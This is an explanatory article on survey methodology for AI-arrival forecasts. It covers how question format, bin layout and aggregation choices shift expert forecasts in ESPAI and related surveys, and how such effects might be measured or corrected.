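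Fast progress on benchmarks doesn't show that the earliest HLMI dates are right either. Epoch AI split its respondents into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate about 2025. Those who expected HLMI later did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Someone who correctly predicts next year's benchmark scores can still misjudge how much work remains after AI has mastered the benchmarks.

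A planner who only wants an accurate date would do better to estimate what forecasters believe, and then move the date earlier by an amount she can state and defend. She can reduce this adjustment when forecasters stop being surprised by progress. If forecasters still underestimate progress, the format with earlier dates may well serve her better today, but she would be relying on two errors of similar size to cancel out, and she couldn't tell when one of them had shrunk.

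To find out which format is more accurate, researchers would need questions whose outcomes don't consistently come in on one side of people's expectations. Zhu and colleagues' questions come closer to this than AI milestones do, and researchers could convert the answers in both formats into cumulative probabilities and score them with one rule. But these questions may not produce the shift seen in ESPAI, because an exchange rate can rise or fall from today's value, while a waiting time can only be longer than zero. A better test would randomly assign fixed years or fixed probabilities to questions about when bridges will open, laws will pass and products will go on sale. Some of these events would come sooner than people expected and others later. If fixed probabilities only make forecast dates earlier, they should score better on the events that come sooner and worse on those that come later.

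## How can a format effect be measured, subtracted or avoided?

Researchers can measure a format effect before a milestone arrives by comparing answers given in one format with answers given in another. Removing the effect is harder, because it takes either a good model of how the format changes answers or a question whose format barely affects them.

### Comparing random groups

A split-sample experiment is the simplest way to detect a format effect. It measures the average difference in answers between the formats, but it doesn't show which people the format influenced or which group's answers were closer to its real beliefs.

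Small groups can miss even a serious effect. Suppose people's probabilities for arrival within 20 years have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. To detect a real gap four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 15.7 × (30/gap)² people in each group:

| Real gap between formats | People needed per format |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 35 |
| 10 points | 141 |
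| 5 points | 565 |

ESPAI asked roughly 850 people per format the HLMI question in 2023, which was more than enough to detect a format effect. The narrower milestones in the 2016 survey had about 20 people per format, and a comparison of groups that small would fail to detect a 20-point gap more than 40% of the time.

Survey designers can test several features at once without a separate sample for each. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) asked people to predict the results of three economics studies and randomly varied the size of the reference values, the units, whether people typed a number or used a slider, and how far the slider extended. Four features with two options each make 16 versions of a survey, but every comparison can use the whole sample if a computer randomly picks each option independently, because about half of the respondents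 get each one.

Most of these choices made little difference. The exception was the slider's range, as forecasts were higher throughout the distribution when it was wider. On a date scale, a higher number is a later year, so extending a slider from 2100 to 2200 might make forecasts later. The size of the effect could be quite different, though, because DellaVigna and colleagues asked about experimental results, which have little in common with waiting times.

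### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can ask each person in both formats to find out whose answers conflict. If someone gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years and later gives it 30% for the same period, they have either changed their mind or misreported their belief at least once.

This check works best when the second question uses a date from the first answer. If a forecaster has given 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2046, any answer between 10% and 50% for 2036 is consistent, so asking about 2036 would catch only large contradictions. Asking about 2046 would also catch small ones, because the only consistent answer is 50%.

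But people remember their earlier answers. According to a project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, some people then give a number similar to their last one, while others use the laws of probability to calculate their next answer from their earlier ones. The calculated answers will seem perfectly consistent, even if the format distorted the answer the person started from.

Memory of an earlier answer can also hide much of the effect of bins. The forecaster in the bins example believes there is a 50% chance of arrival within 10 years but reports 36.7% when she fills in six linear bins. If she is then asked a yes/no question about arrival within 10 years, the format pulls her towards 50%, which is already her belief, so she would say 50% if she didn't remember the bins. If she instead answers halfway between 50% and her earlier 36.7%, at 43.3%, the measured gap is 6.7 points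 rather than 13.3. A researcher who ignores memory will then think the bins have half as much influence as they do.

More time between the questions should weaken people's memory of their first answers. Zhu and colleagues gave each participant the same two sets of questions in the first and fifth surveys of their study, with the formats swapped, and three other sets in between. When the questions are about AI dates, though, a new model might come out during a long gap and change people's minds.

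A researcher can separate the effect of format from a change in beliefs by giving half of the people the formats in the opposite order. If format B raises the probabilities people give by d compared with format A, and their beliefs change by c between the surveys, then the average answer changes by c + d in the group that gets A first and by c − d in the group that gets B first. For example, if the first group's average rises by 25 points and the second group's falls by 15, then c is 5 points and d is 20. This assumes that people's earlier answers no longer influence their later ones. The researcher can check by comparing only the two groups' first answers, which are an ordinary split-sample experiment.

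### Estimating the pull from two bin layouts

Researchers can also compare the answers of two groups given different bins to estimate how strongly the bins pull people towards giving each bin the same probability. Both sets of bins need a boundary at the same date, called a *shared cut*. In the mixture model, λ is the strength of the pull, and F is the probability of arrival by the shared cut that people would report if the bins had no influence.

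Suppose a of the n bins in the first layout end by the shared cut, and b of the m bins in the second. The two groups report:

R₁ = λa/n + (1 − λ)F

R₂ = λb/m + (1 − λ)F

Random assignment makes F the same in both groups, apart from chance. Subtracting one line from the other removes it:

λ = (R₁ − R₂) / (a/n − b/m)

The researcher can then put λ back into the first line to find F:

F = (R₁ − λa/n) / (1 − λ)

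The linear and logarithmic layouts from the earlier example both have a cut at 10 years. One of the six linear bins ends by then, and the reported probability is 36.7%. Four of the six logarithmic bins end by then, and the reported probability is 56.7%. So λ = (0.367 − 0.567) / (1/6 − 4/6) = 0.4. Removing the pull gives (36.7% − 6.7%) / 0.6 = 50% for the linear answer and (56.7% − 26.7%) / 0.6 = 50% for the logarithmic answer, which is what the forecaster believes.

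Both layouts also have a cut at 20 years, where the reported probabilities of 58.7% and 78.7% again give λ = 0.4. In a real survey, a second shared cut tests the model. If the two estimates of λ differ by more than chance allows, the bins influence people in some other way, and the formula won't remove the effect.

The layouts should place very different shares of their bins before the shared cut. With 100 people per layout and a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The layouts in the example differ by 0.5 in their share of bins before year 10. Dividing by that gap gives λ a standard error of 0.07, so an estimate of 0.4 is reasonably precise. If the shares differed by only 0.1, the standard error would be 0.35, and the same estimate would be too imprecise to be of much use.

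### Where the subtraction goes wrong

In the American inflation survey, the three comparisons in which Becker and colleagues split or merged the central bins give estimates of λ of 0.32, 0.53 and 0.36. The differences may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the first estimate runs from about 0 to 0.65. Even so, an analyst who had run only one comparison would have made a noticeably different correction depending on which one it was.

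Subtraction can also produce negative probabilities. With λ at 0.4, the pull alone would have put 20% on falling prices in the standard layout, but respondents gave that outcome only 9.3%. The formula therefore gives (9.3% − 20%) / 0.6, or about −18%.

The correction gives a negative probability to any bin that received less than λ/n, which happens often because people leave bins empty. If someone uses only six of the ten bins, as the average respondent did, correcting their answers with a λ of 0.4 gives each of the four empty bins a probability of −6.7%, and the other six add up to 127%. An analyst could set the negative values to zero and scale the rest down to total 100%, but this undoes part of the correction.

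Another problem is that λ varies from person to person, since knowledge of the subject weakens the pull of the bins, as Fox and Clemen found in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*. Suppose half of a panel has firm views, ignores the bins (λ = 0) and gives transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving within 10 years. The other half believes the chance is 20% but is easily swayed by the bins (λ = 0.8). The panel's average belief is 50%.

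| | Linear bins | Logarithmic bins |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the firm half | 80% | 80% |
| Reported by the swayed half | 17.3% | 57.3% |
| Average report | 48.7% | 68.7% |
| Average after removing the pull | 70% | 70% |

The corrected result is 20 points too high, even though the estimate of λ, 0.4, is the correct average for the panel and the layouts agree exactly after the correction. For the linear bins, this is much worse than the uncorrected answer. The error arises because the formula gives each person a weight of 1 − λ, so those who ignore the bins count five times as much as those who are easily swayed. The correction would give the right average if the strength of the bins' pull were unrelated to people's beliefs. A researcher might have good reasons to trust the half who ignore the bins more, but should make that choice openly.

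The formula also fails if people aren't randomly assigned to the layouts. Suppose a researcher compares two published surveys, one with the linear bins and one with the logarithmic bins, and the respondents to the logarithmic survey really did expect AI somewhat sooner. If the true value of λ is 0.4, each 5 percentage points of real disagreement about the chance of arrival within 10 years would add about 0.06 to it. The formula would treat all of this disagreement as an effect of the bins and remove it from the corrected results.

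### Models that correct individual answers

Clemen and Ulu proposed a correction that needs only one group in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*. It relies on a property they call interior additivity, which concerns the differences between a person's answers. For example, in the mixture model, a person asked yes-or-no questions about date ranges will report λ/2 + (1 − λ)p for a range they believe has probability p. The λ/2 is the same for every range, so subtracting one answer from another removes it.

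The forecaster from the bins example believes there is a 50% chance of transformative AI within 10 years and about a 75.6% chance within 20. With λ at 0.4, she reports 50% and 65.4%. The difference of 15.4 points is 0.6 times the 25.6% chance she believes there is of arrival in the years between. All such differences shrink by the same factor, so they stay in the right proportion to one another. If the analyst can find the difference for every bin, the differences add up to 1 − λ, here 60%, and dividing each by 0.6 recovers the forecaster's beliefs.

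The bins at either end require strange questions. For the first 10 years, the analyst could ask for the probability that AI arrives either within 10 years or between 20 and 30 years from now, then subtract the answer for 20 to 30 years alone. Clemen and Ulu report preliminary evidence that their method reduces partition dependence. The method looks less promising for dates near the present, when people are often sure that AI won't arrive. With λ at 0.4, nobody would report less than 20% for any range, but the median ESPAI respondent gave FAOL a 0% chance of arriving within 10 years.

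The method also requires many related questions, so people have more earlier answers that can influence their later ones. Prava and colleagues' model in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* accounts for this by including earlier answers as anchors. Analysts can ask about overlapping ranges to estimate the weight of each anchor and work back to each person's underlying belief.

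Roughly, the analyst looks for the beliefs and weights that best reproduce all the answers. According to Grantome's project report, the team used weighted least squares, which minimises the squared errors while giving some answers more influence than others. The team tested the method on students and a broader online group, and found both partition dependence and the influence of earlier answers for most people and most questions. Changing the order of the questions, or whether they appeared on the same page, changed the size of the biases but didn't eliminate them.

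That result is the best argument for statistical corrections, since it suggests that careful design alone won't be enough. But this kind of model needs several answers from each person to estimate several weights, and a typical survey of AI researchers asks each person for only three. The team recommends comparing the original and corrected results to see whether the difference would change a decision. For AI dates, this seems a better use of the model than publishing the corrected median on its own.

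Other models can avoid negative probabilities. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) assumes that people want to report something close to what they believe but also tend to spread probability evenly across the bins. One standard way to write this trade-off makes each reported probability proportional to pᵅ, where p is the person's belief about that bin and α lies between 0 and 1. Reports match beliefs when α is 1 and become more even as α falls, until at 0 people give the same probability to every bin they consider possible. To undo this effect, the analyst raises each reported probability to the power 1/α and scales the results to total 100%.

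The two models can disagree about the same answers. Suppose a forecaster fills in the linear bins and leaves the last two empty:

| Years ahead | Reported | Mixture model, λ = 0.4 | Mixture model, negatives set to zero | Power model, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 50% | 72.2% | 57.8% | 68.5% |
| 10–20 | 30% | 38.9% | 31.1% | 24.7% |
| 20–30 | 15% | 13.9% | 11.1% | 6.2% |
| 30–40 | 5% | −2.8% | 0% | 0.7% |
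| 40–50 | 0% | −11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| More than 50, or never | 0% | −11.1% | 0% | 0% |

All three corrections raise the chance of arrival within 10 years, but the increase ranges from 8 to 22 percentage points. The power model handles empty bins more sensibly, because a bin that a respondent considers impossible stays at zero. But it can't recover a small probability that the respondent rounded down to zero. For AI dates, this matters most in the last bin, where an empty box might mean "impossible" or just "unlikely".

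### Can the same approach work for years and probabilities?

Partition dependence doesn't explain the gap between fixed years and fixed probabilities, so subtracting λ won't close it. An analyst could try to model another possible cause, such as the one mentioned earlier, that people start from the present and adjust too little. If they move only a fraction s of the way in either format, the waiting times and probabilities they report are both s times what they believe, and dividing by s recovers their beliefs.

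The median answers for HLMI in 2023 are enough to estimate s. With fixed probabilities, the 50% date was 20 years away, so the real date would be 20/s years away. With fixed years, the probabilities were 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40, so the real probabilities would be 30%/s and 50%/s. If the real probability rises linearly between 20 and 40 years, the two formats agree only when s is about 0.74. The real probabilities are then about 41% and 68%, and both formats give a 50% date 27 years away.

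The estimate of 27 years assumes that both formats are equally biased, which no experiment has tested. The data would fit other assumptions just as well. If only the fixed-years answers were wrong, the real median would be 20 years, and if only the fixed-probabilities answers were wrong, it would be 40. The estimate also treats the median answers as if they came from one person.

The fraction doesn't seem to apply to other questions either. For FAOL, the fixed-probabilities group put the 10% date 40 years away, while the fixed-years group gave 2% within 20 years and 10% within 50. The same calculation gives an s of about 0.88. Applying the HLMI value of 0.74 would move the 10% date to 54 years and raise the probability within 50 years to 13.5%, so the fixed-years forecast would become the earlier of the two instead of the later.

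Analysts can correct intervals that are too narrow in a similar way. They ask people about quantities whose true values are known, then widen the intervals until the right share contains the true value. Grantome's project report describes this for experts' judgments about the thermal performance of buildings, and the corrected intervals also did better on data that the team had set aside. The lower and upper limits usually needed quite different adjustments, so it would be a mistake to move the 10% and 90% dates in AI forecasts by the same factor. The bigger difficulty is finding suitable practice questions, since nobody knows whether someone who is overconfident about buildings is equally overconfident about transformative AI.

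### Letting people choose their own range

Since corrections are so uncertain, a designer might do better to prevent the effect. One way is to first ask respondents for the earliest and latest dates they find plausible, then build the bins or slider around those dates. The slider result from DellaVigna and colleagues suggests this could help, because respondents would set the range instead of the designer.

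It should also reduce the harm from partition dependence. Suppose the forecaster from the bins example, whose median is 10 years, says arrival will plausibly take between 2.5 and 40 years, and the software offers her boundaries at 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 40 years. Three of her six bins end by year 10, which matches her 50% belief, so a pull towards giving every bin the same probability does not move her median.

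The spacing of the bins still matters. If the software instead divided the same range into four equal parts, with an extra bin at each end, a λ of 0.4 would move her reported median to about 13 years, which is better than the 16 years from the designer's linear bins but still too late.

A person's own range will often be too narrow, as stated intervals usually are. The designer should therefore keep a bin on each side of the range, and could ask what might make AI arrive before the earliest date or after the latest. The designer should also ask separately whether AI might never arrive, so that nobody has to invent a latest date.

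### Randomising the layout

A designer who must use fixed bins can give different people different layouts. Comparing their answers measures the effect of the layout, but averaging the answers only replaces the effect of one layout with the average effect of several. In the earlier example, the forecaster's colleague believed the chance of arrival within 10 years was 8.3%, and would report 11.6% with the linear bins and 31.6% with the logarithmic ones. If everyone in a group shared her beliefs and half got each layout, their average answer would be 21.6%, still more than twice what they believe.

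Averaging across layouts works well only when their average share of bins before a date is close to the probability people believe. Here that share is about 42%, so averaging works for someone who believes 50% but not for someone who believes 8.3%. Randomising is useful mainly because it lets readers see how far the result depends on the bins. Reporting 11.6% from one layout and 31.6% from the other is more informative than reporting only their average, 21.6%.

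### Returning contradictions and showing the curve

Software can ask for forecasts in both formats and flag answers that conflict. If someone gives 2046 as her 50% date but only a 30% chance of arrival by then, the software could ask which answer she would like to change. It could also show her the curve that her answers imply.

The simplest version checks only that the probability doesn't fall as the date gets later. It would have caught the reversed and bell-shaped answers in the study by Zhu and colleagues.

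It is less clear that asking respondents to revise subtler contradictions makes their answers more faithful. People may change whichever number is easier to edit, or keep the first one because they have already committed to it. The designer should therefore randomise which format comes first and save the original answers. If most people kept their fixed-years probabilities and moved their fixed-probabilities dates later, regardless of which format came first, this would suggest that they trust the fixed-years answers more. No one seems to have published such a test with AI dates.

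Ordinary respondents can answer questions about a whole distribution. *Eliciting Beliefs as Distributions in Online Surveys* (2021) presents a method for collecting distributions from citizens in regular online surveys, and reports that it is reliable and easy to use. But people can miss errors in a curve even when it is shown to them. Metaculus users could see their curves during the 2022 mpox outbreak, and many still left probability on impossible case counts. For a date question, a sentence such as "You give a 10% chance that it takes until 2058 or later" would probably be harder to overlook than a thin tail on a logarithmic axis.

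Feedback could also make people overconfident. Hu and Simmons found that filling in a distribution often raised people's confidence, so a designer who adds a curve should show it to a random half of the sample and compare their forecasts with those of the other half.

### Working with a facilitator

A trained facilitator can ask experts what they mean and challenge inconsistent answers. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, is a widely used protocol for such sessions. The experts review the evidence and then make their own judgments privately, usually starting with the limits of the plausible range. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's judgments and shows the curves to the group. The experts then discuss their differences and agree on a distribution that an impartial observer might reasonably hold after listening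 to them.

This protocol addresses several problems with online surveys, because experts choose their own limits, have time to think, and can see what their answers imply. But the facilitator still chooses the format, and partition dependence affects even leading decision analysts. No one appears to have published a randomized comparison of a SHELF session and an online survey for AI dates, so it isn't known how much the sessions would reduce the gap.

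The discussion can also introduce new errors, for example if everyone defers to the most senior researcher. A SHELF session suits a handful of experts, while ESPAI surveys thousands, so a sensible compromise would be to hold a few sessions alongside a large survey. If the experts in the sessions were a random sample of the survey's respondents, a large difference between the results would be a reason to suspect the survey's format.

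### Time and dropout

Every remedy except randomising the layout requires more work from each respondent. The median expert already spent 44 minutes on each LEAP survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Adding ten minutes to a survey would take the 339 experts about 56 more hours in total. LEAP also pays members of the public $8 per survey, or $13.71 an hour, which implies about 35 minutes of work, so longer surveys would cost more.

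Longer surveys can also change who finishes them. Suppose 30% of a group would give AGI a 20% chance by some date, and the rest would give it 50%. The average is 41%. If the doubters all get bored and quit a longer survey, the average rises to 50%, although no one has changed their mind. A designer comparing the long survey with a short one could mistake this 9-point rise for an effect of the format. She can avoid this by analysing people in their originally assigned groups and by saving their answers to the first question in case they quit.

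No published figures seem to show how many AI researchers each remedy would discourage from taking part. Survey designers can limit the burden by having only a random fifth of the sample answer in both formats and giving everyone else a short survey. Comparing that fifth's answers in the two formats would show how much the format matters.

### LEAP's tests

The Forecasting Research Institute is well placed to run these experiments because its panel answers surveys repeatedly. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, has said that LEAP includes tests of how its questions are framed and of the setting in which people answer, and that the institute will share more about them. No results appear to have been published. Murphy also said that the team had tried versions of the three-scenario question that included a section on current AI capabilities, but that longer surveys can add noise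 and bias.

The report also checked whether careless or confused respondents might explain why the public expected slower progress than experts. It compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who hadn't, and neither group consistently expected more progress. This makes carelessness a less likely explanation, but the format can still influence careful respondents.

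LEAP's first surveys also suggest a way to test for a framing effect. When panelists forecast the share of American work hours in which people would use generative AI, they saw a current figure of 2%, but a later version of the source implied about 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, which is nine times the figure shown but only about four times the later one. If experts were multiplying the current level, they might have forecast a much higher share after seeing the later figure. The institute could test this by randomly showing panelists one figure or the other. The effect may well be small, since DellaVigna and colleagues found that forecasts generally changed little when they varied the reference values.

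LEAP uses both of the formats that ESPAI compares, but for different kinds of question. Panelists give probabilities for fixed dates when they forecast an event, such as AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem. For quantities, such as benchmark scores, they usually give the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. Comparing the two sets of answers wouldn't isolate the effect of format, because the questions also differ in subject.

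The institute could instead ask half of the experts for the probability of AGI by fixed years and the other half for the years by which AGI has fixed probabilities of arriving, then swap the formats in a later wave. With 339 experts and a standard deviation of 30 points, the first wave alone would have a good chance of detecting a gap of about 9 points, so it would probably detect an effect half the size of ESPAI's 20-point gap for HLMI.

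## How should answers from different formats be combined into one forecast?

A survey with two formats produces two sets of answers, but most readers want one date. For the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues combined 1,714 people's answers into one forecast, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Each person's answers gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's pairs and averaged the curves.

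Adamczewski reanalyzed the same survey data, making different choices at both steps and merging the answers about HLMI with those about FAOL. His curve reaches 50% in 2073, 26 years later than the published HLMI date and 43 years earlier than the published FAOL date of 2116.

### From three answers to a curve

An analyst can combine answers from different formats by turning each person's answers into a full curve of probability by year, then looking up everyone's probability for any given year. The raw answers can't be averaged together because half of the HLMI respondents gave probabilities for 2033, 2043 and 2063, while the other half gave years. The FAOL question also offered a date 50 years ahead where the HLMI question offered 40, and the calendar years change with every round. An analyst who is interested in only one question and one format can use the raw answers as they are.

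Grace and colleagues use gamma curves, which have two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale. An analyst can therefore make the curve pass through two of a person's answers, but it will pass through the third only by luck. It sometimes comes close, as with the median fixed-probabilities answers for HLMI. These were 5, 20 and 50 years, and a gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years gives 5, 20 and 53.

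Other answers don't fit a gamma curve at all. Suppose someone sees a small chance of an early breakthrough and otherwise expects HLMI in about half a century, so she gives 10% within 10 years, 50% within 50 and 90% within 60. A gamma curve through her first two answers doesn't reach 90% for almost 150 years. One through her last two reaches 10% only after 41 years and puts practically no probability on the first 10 years.

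To choose between such curves, Grace and colleagues took the one with the smallest squared error. The error is (p − q)², summed over the three answers, where p is the person's answer and q is the curve's probability at the same date. In the example, the curve through the first two answers gives about 57% at 60 years, an error of about 0.11. The curve through the last two gives 0% where she answered 10%, an error of 0.01. The rule therefore favours the second curve, even though it leaves out her chance of an early breakthrough.

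Adamczewski found this pattern in the real data. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance above 99.98%. The odds (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) rose from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1, a 777-fold change. In the worst fits, the curve always missed the 10% or the 90% answer rather than the 50% one. This is because a curve can overshoot a 90% answer by at most 10 points, which adds at most 0.01 to the squared error, while missing a 50% answer can add up to 0.25.

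He recommends *log loss* instead, which is −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)], again added up over the answers. It keeps rising as the curve approaches certainty. The table shows both penalties for a person who answered 90%, after subtracting the log loss of a perfect match:

| Probability on the curve | Odds | Squared error | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 0.0025 | 0.02 |
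| 99% | 99 to 1 | 0.0081 | 0.14 |
| 99.986% | 7,000 to 1 | 0.0100 | 0.56 |

Between the last two rows, the odds rise 70-fold but the squared error hardly changes. The extra log loss roughly quadruples, so an analyst who minimises log loss will usually choose a curve that misses all three answers slightly.

Adamczewski also developed a family of "flexible" curves that pass exactly through all three answers. The mathematics behind them is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves, so other researchers can check the results.

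### Why better curves hardly change the result

Correcting the poor fits barely changed the published dates, even though squared error had fit more than 15% of the data Adamczewski examined extremely poorly. He tried log loss, the flexible curves and several other standard families, and none had a dramatic effect on the combined forecast.

He admits he doesn't fully understand why, but suggests that most of the original fits were acceptable. Averaging also helps explain it. If 15% of respondents have curves that are 10 percentage points too high in some year, the average for that year rises by only 1.5 points. The effect would usually be smaller, because people's curves are wrong in different years and directions.

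This is good evidence that the published HLMI date isn't an artifact of the gamma curve, but weaker evidence about distant FAOL dates, because any family of curves has to be extrapolated past the last date on the form.

### Mean or median across people

An analyst can combine the curves vertically, by taking everyone's probabilities for a given year, or horizontally, by taking everyone's years for a given probability. Grace and colleagues take the vertical mean, which keeps a few very large answers from dominating the result. Adamczewski uses the median across people.

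The mean and the median can give quite different forecasts. Suppose three people have the following cumulative probabilities:

| Years ahead | Ana | Ben | Carol | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 20 | 80% | 30% | 1% | 37% | 30% |
| 30 | 91% | 50% | 3% | 48% | 50% |
| 50 | 97% | 80% | 6% | 61% | 80% |
| 100 | 100% | 95% | 15% | 70% | 95% |

The median reaches 50% after 30 years and the mean after about 33, but the two forecasts differ much more elsewhere. The mean reaches 20% after 10 years because Ana is very optimistic, and hasn't reached 80% after a century because Carol is very doubtful. The median matches Ben's forecast throughout, reaching 20% after about 15 years and 80% after 50. For all six milestones Adamczewski plotted, the median also starts below the mean and later overtakes it, so it gives a more confident forecast.

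A good argument for the mean is that a planner who thinks one of the three is right, but has no idea which, should set her own probability for each year to the mean of theirs. The median discards information she might want, since it would stay the same if Carol's 6% for year 50 were 0% or 79%.

The median can also be unstable when a group is sharply divided, as ESPAI respondents are about FAOL. Suppose 51 of 101 people give a milestone a 5% chance by 2100 and the other 50 give it 95%. The median is 5%, but if one person moves from the lower group to the upper, it jumps to 95%, while the mean rises by less than one percentage point.

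Adamczewski prefers the median because it gives the same curve whether he combines probabilities or years. He thought this was probably a theorem but hadn't proved it. It can be proved for an odd number of people with steadily rising curves. If the median probability for 2050 among 101 people is at least 40%, then at least 51 of them give 2050 a probability of at least 40%. Those 51 people each reach 40% by 2050, so the median year for reaching 40% is also 2050 or earlier. The same reasoning works in reverse. The two curves can differ for an even number of people, because the median is then the average of the two middle answers, but in a group of hundreds those two answers are usually almost identical.

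### The geometric mean of odds

Some researchers recommend combining forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds. An analyst multiplies the odds from n people together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. This gives more weight to very small and very large probabilities than the ordinary mean does. In Adamczewski's example, one pair of forecasters answers 1% and 10%, and another answers 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary means are almost the same, 5.5% and 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds is 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second.

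The method fails on the ESPAI data because many people answer exactly 0% or 100%. A probability of 0% has odds of zero, and multiplying by zero gives zero, so one such answer makes the group's forecast 0% even if a thousand others said 50%. Similarly, one answer of 100% makes the forecast 100%. If the group contains both, the result is undefined. Rounding adds another problem, because computers store numbers near zero more precisely than numbers near one. They round a fitted probability extremely close to 100% up to exactly 100%, but don't round one equally close to 0% down to zero.

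An analyst could avoid this by capping extreme answers, a technique called *winsorizing*, but the result then depends heavily on the cap. Suppose one person says 0% and another says 50%:

| Lowest probability allowed | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

For this reason, Adamczewski doesn't recommend the technique for a headline result, but he used it to study the ordinary mean. On the HLMI and FAOL data, the mean of probabilities gives roughly the same result as a geometric mean of odds with caps at 10% and 90%. He considers those caps extreme because the survey asks people for their 10% and 90% dates.

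### Merging HLMI and FAOL

Adamczewski argues that HLMI and FAOL are similar enough for analysts to treat them as two wordings of one question. He pooled both sets of answers before taking the median. More than twice as many people had answered about HLMI, so the HLMI answers would have had 69% of the weight. He resampled the FAOL answers to give each milestone half the weight.

The table compares his merged curve with his reconstruction of the original method. The last row is an estimate of what he would have found if he had merged the two milestones but kept the mean. It comes from linear interpolation, using the dates in the rows above and the 10% date of 2037 that Grace and colleagues give for FAOL.

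| Milestone | Combined by | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| Both (estimate) | Mean | About 2037 | About 2080 | Long after 2110 |

The reconstruction gives a 50% date for FAOL of 2110, while the published date is 2116. The curve rises so slowly around these dates that a difference of 3 percentage points or less could explain the gap.

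The 50% date changes mainly because the milestones are merged, since the mean and the median give similar dates for the merged group. The 20% and 80% dates depend much more on how the analyst combines people's forecasts. The merged 80% date of 2103 is earlier than the date for either milestone alone. This couldn't happen if Adamczewski had kept the mean. In 2110, for example, the merged mean would be 65%, halfway between 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL.

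Adamczewski's suggested summary, which uses the median, gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048. Using the mean of the same answers would raise that to roughly one in three, and a government might prepare for a one-in-three chance but ignore a 20% one. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", compared with "moderate" for merging the milestones, and calls the mean a reasonable option.

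### The case for one headline date

His main argument for merging is that readers will remember only one date, and publishing two lets them choose whichever suits them. To see which one writers choose, he checked the first 20 papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Six reported only the HLMI result, none reported only the FAOL result, one reported both, and 13 reported neither.

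The sample is small, but the pattern is unlikely to be chance. If writers who report only one result were equally likely to pick either, all six would pick HLMI only 1.6% of the time (1 in 64). But they may not have chosen the date to suit their argument. The paper's abstract gives the HLMI date first, and more people answered that question.

Grace (2022), who led the survey, had already acknowledged this problem in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, where she announced a forecast of 37 years for HLMI and wrote that it "biasedly" left out the answers about FAOL. News coverage also tends to give FAOL less attention. The headline of a VentureBeat article about the 2023 round gave a 50% chance that AI would beat humans at all tasks within 20 years, and the article mentioned FAOL only in the body text.

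Writers who report both dates can still mislead readers about why they differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain the later date, but survey respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption.

Readers can also interpret a merged date selectively. The title of *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, a post that shared Adamczewski's results on another forum, is true only for people who had heard the HLMI date. Anyone who had been told 2116 would find 2073 much shorter. The post also uses the results to introduce a $10,000 bet that superintelligent AI won't arrive by the end of 2028, which concerns yet another milestone.

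In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts recommended the reanalysis and called its changes improvements, but doesn't seem to have adopted a merged date. The October 2025 journal version of the 2023 survey reports HLMI and FAOL separately, and Portfolio gives separate dates for the latest round.

### Why averaging may not cancel the biases

AI Impacts acknowledges that experts' answers are inconsistent across formats and says it has mitigated this by using several. Asking in several formats reveals the inconsistency, but averaging the answers cancels the formats' biases only if they point in opposite directions and are about the same size.

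Suppose respondents share one belief about when HLMI has a 50% chance of having arrived. In 2023, fixed years gave 34 years and fixed probabilities gave 17. The midpoint is 25.5 years, close to the 24 years that Grace and colleagues got by averaging curves instead of dates. The error depends on what the respondents believe:

| Actual belief | Error with fixed years | Error with fixed probabilities | Error of the midpoint |
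|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 22 years late | 5 years late | 13.5 years late |
| 17 years | 17 years late | None | 8.5 years late |
| 25.5 years | 8.5 years late | 8.5 years early | None |
| 34 years | None | 17 years early | 8.5 years early |
| 40 years | 6 years early | 23 years early | 14.5 years early |

The midpoint between two formats' answers is never further from the respondent's belief than the worse answer, so averaging is a sensible precaution for an analyst who can't tell which format is better. But the midpoint is often further off than the better answer, and if both formats are biased in the same direction, averaging can't remove the bias.

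Surveying more people doesn't help either. Grace and colleagues note that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate. This works when people's errors are independent, because the high and low ones tend to cancel. A format pushes many people in the same direction, so its effect remains in the average however many respond. The 95% confidence band around the published curve shows only how much the average might change with a different sample of researchers, so it doesn't include this error. The band narrowed in 2023 because the sample was larger.

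The choice of weights is also a problem because it affects the combined date. In the published HLMI curve, each format counts for about half because the survey team assigned half of the respondents to each. If the team had assigned three-quarters of them to the fixed-probabilities format, the combined date would have been earlier, even with no change in researchers' opinions. Adamczewski's equal weights for HLMI and FAOL are also a choice. If the survey added a third description of full automation and he weighted all three equally, the merged date would probably change.

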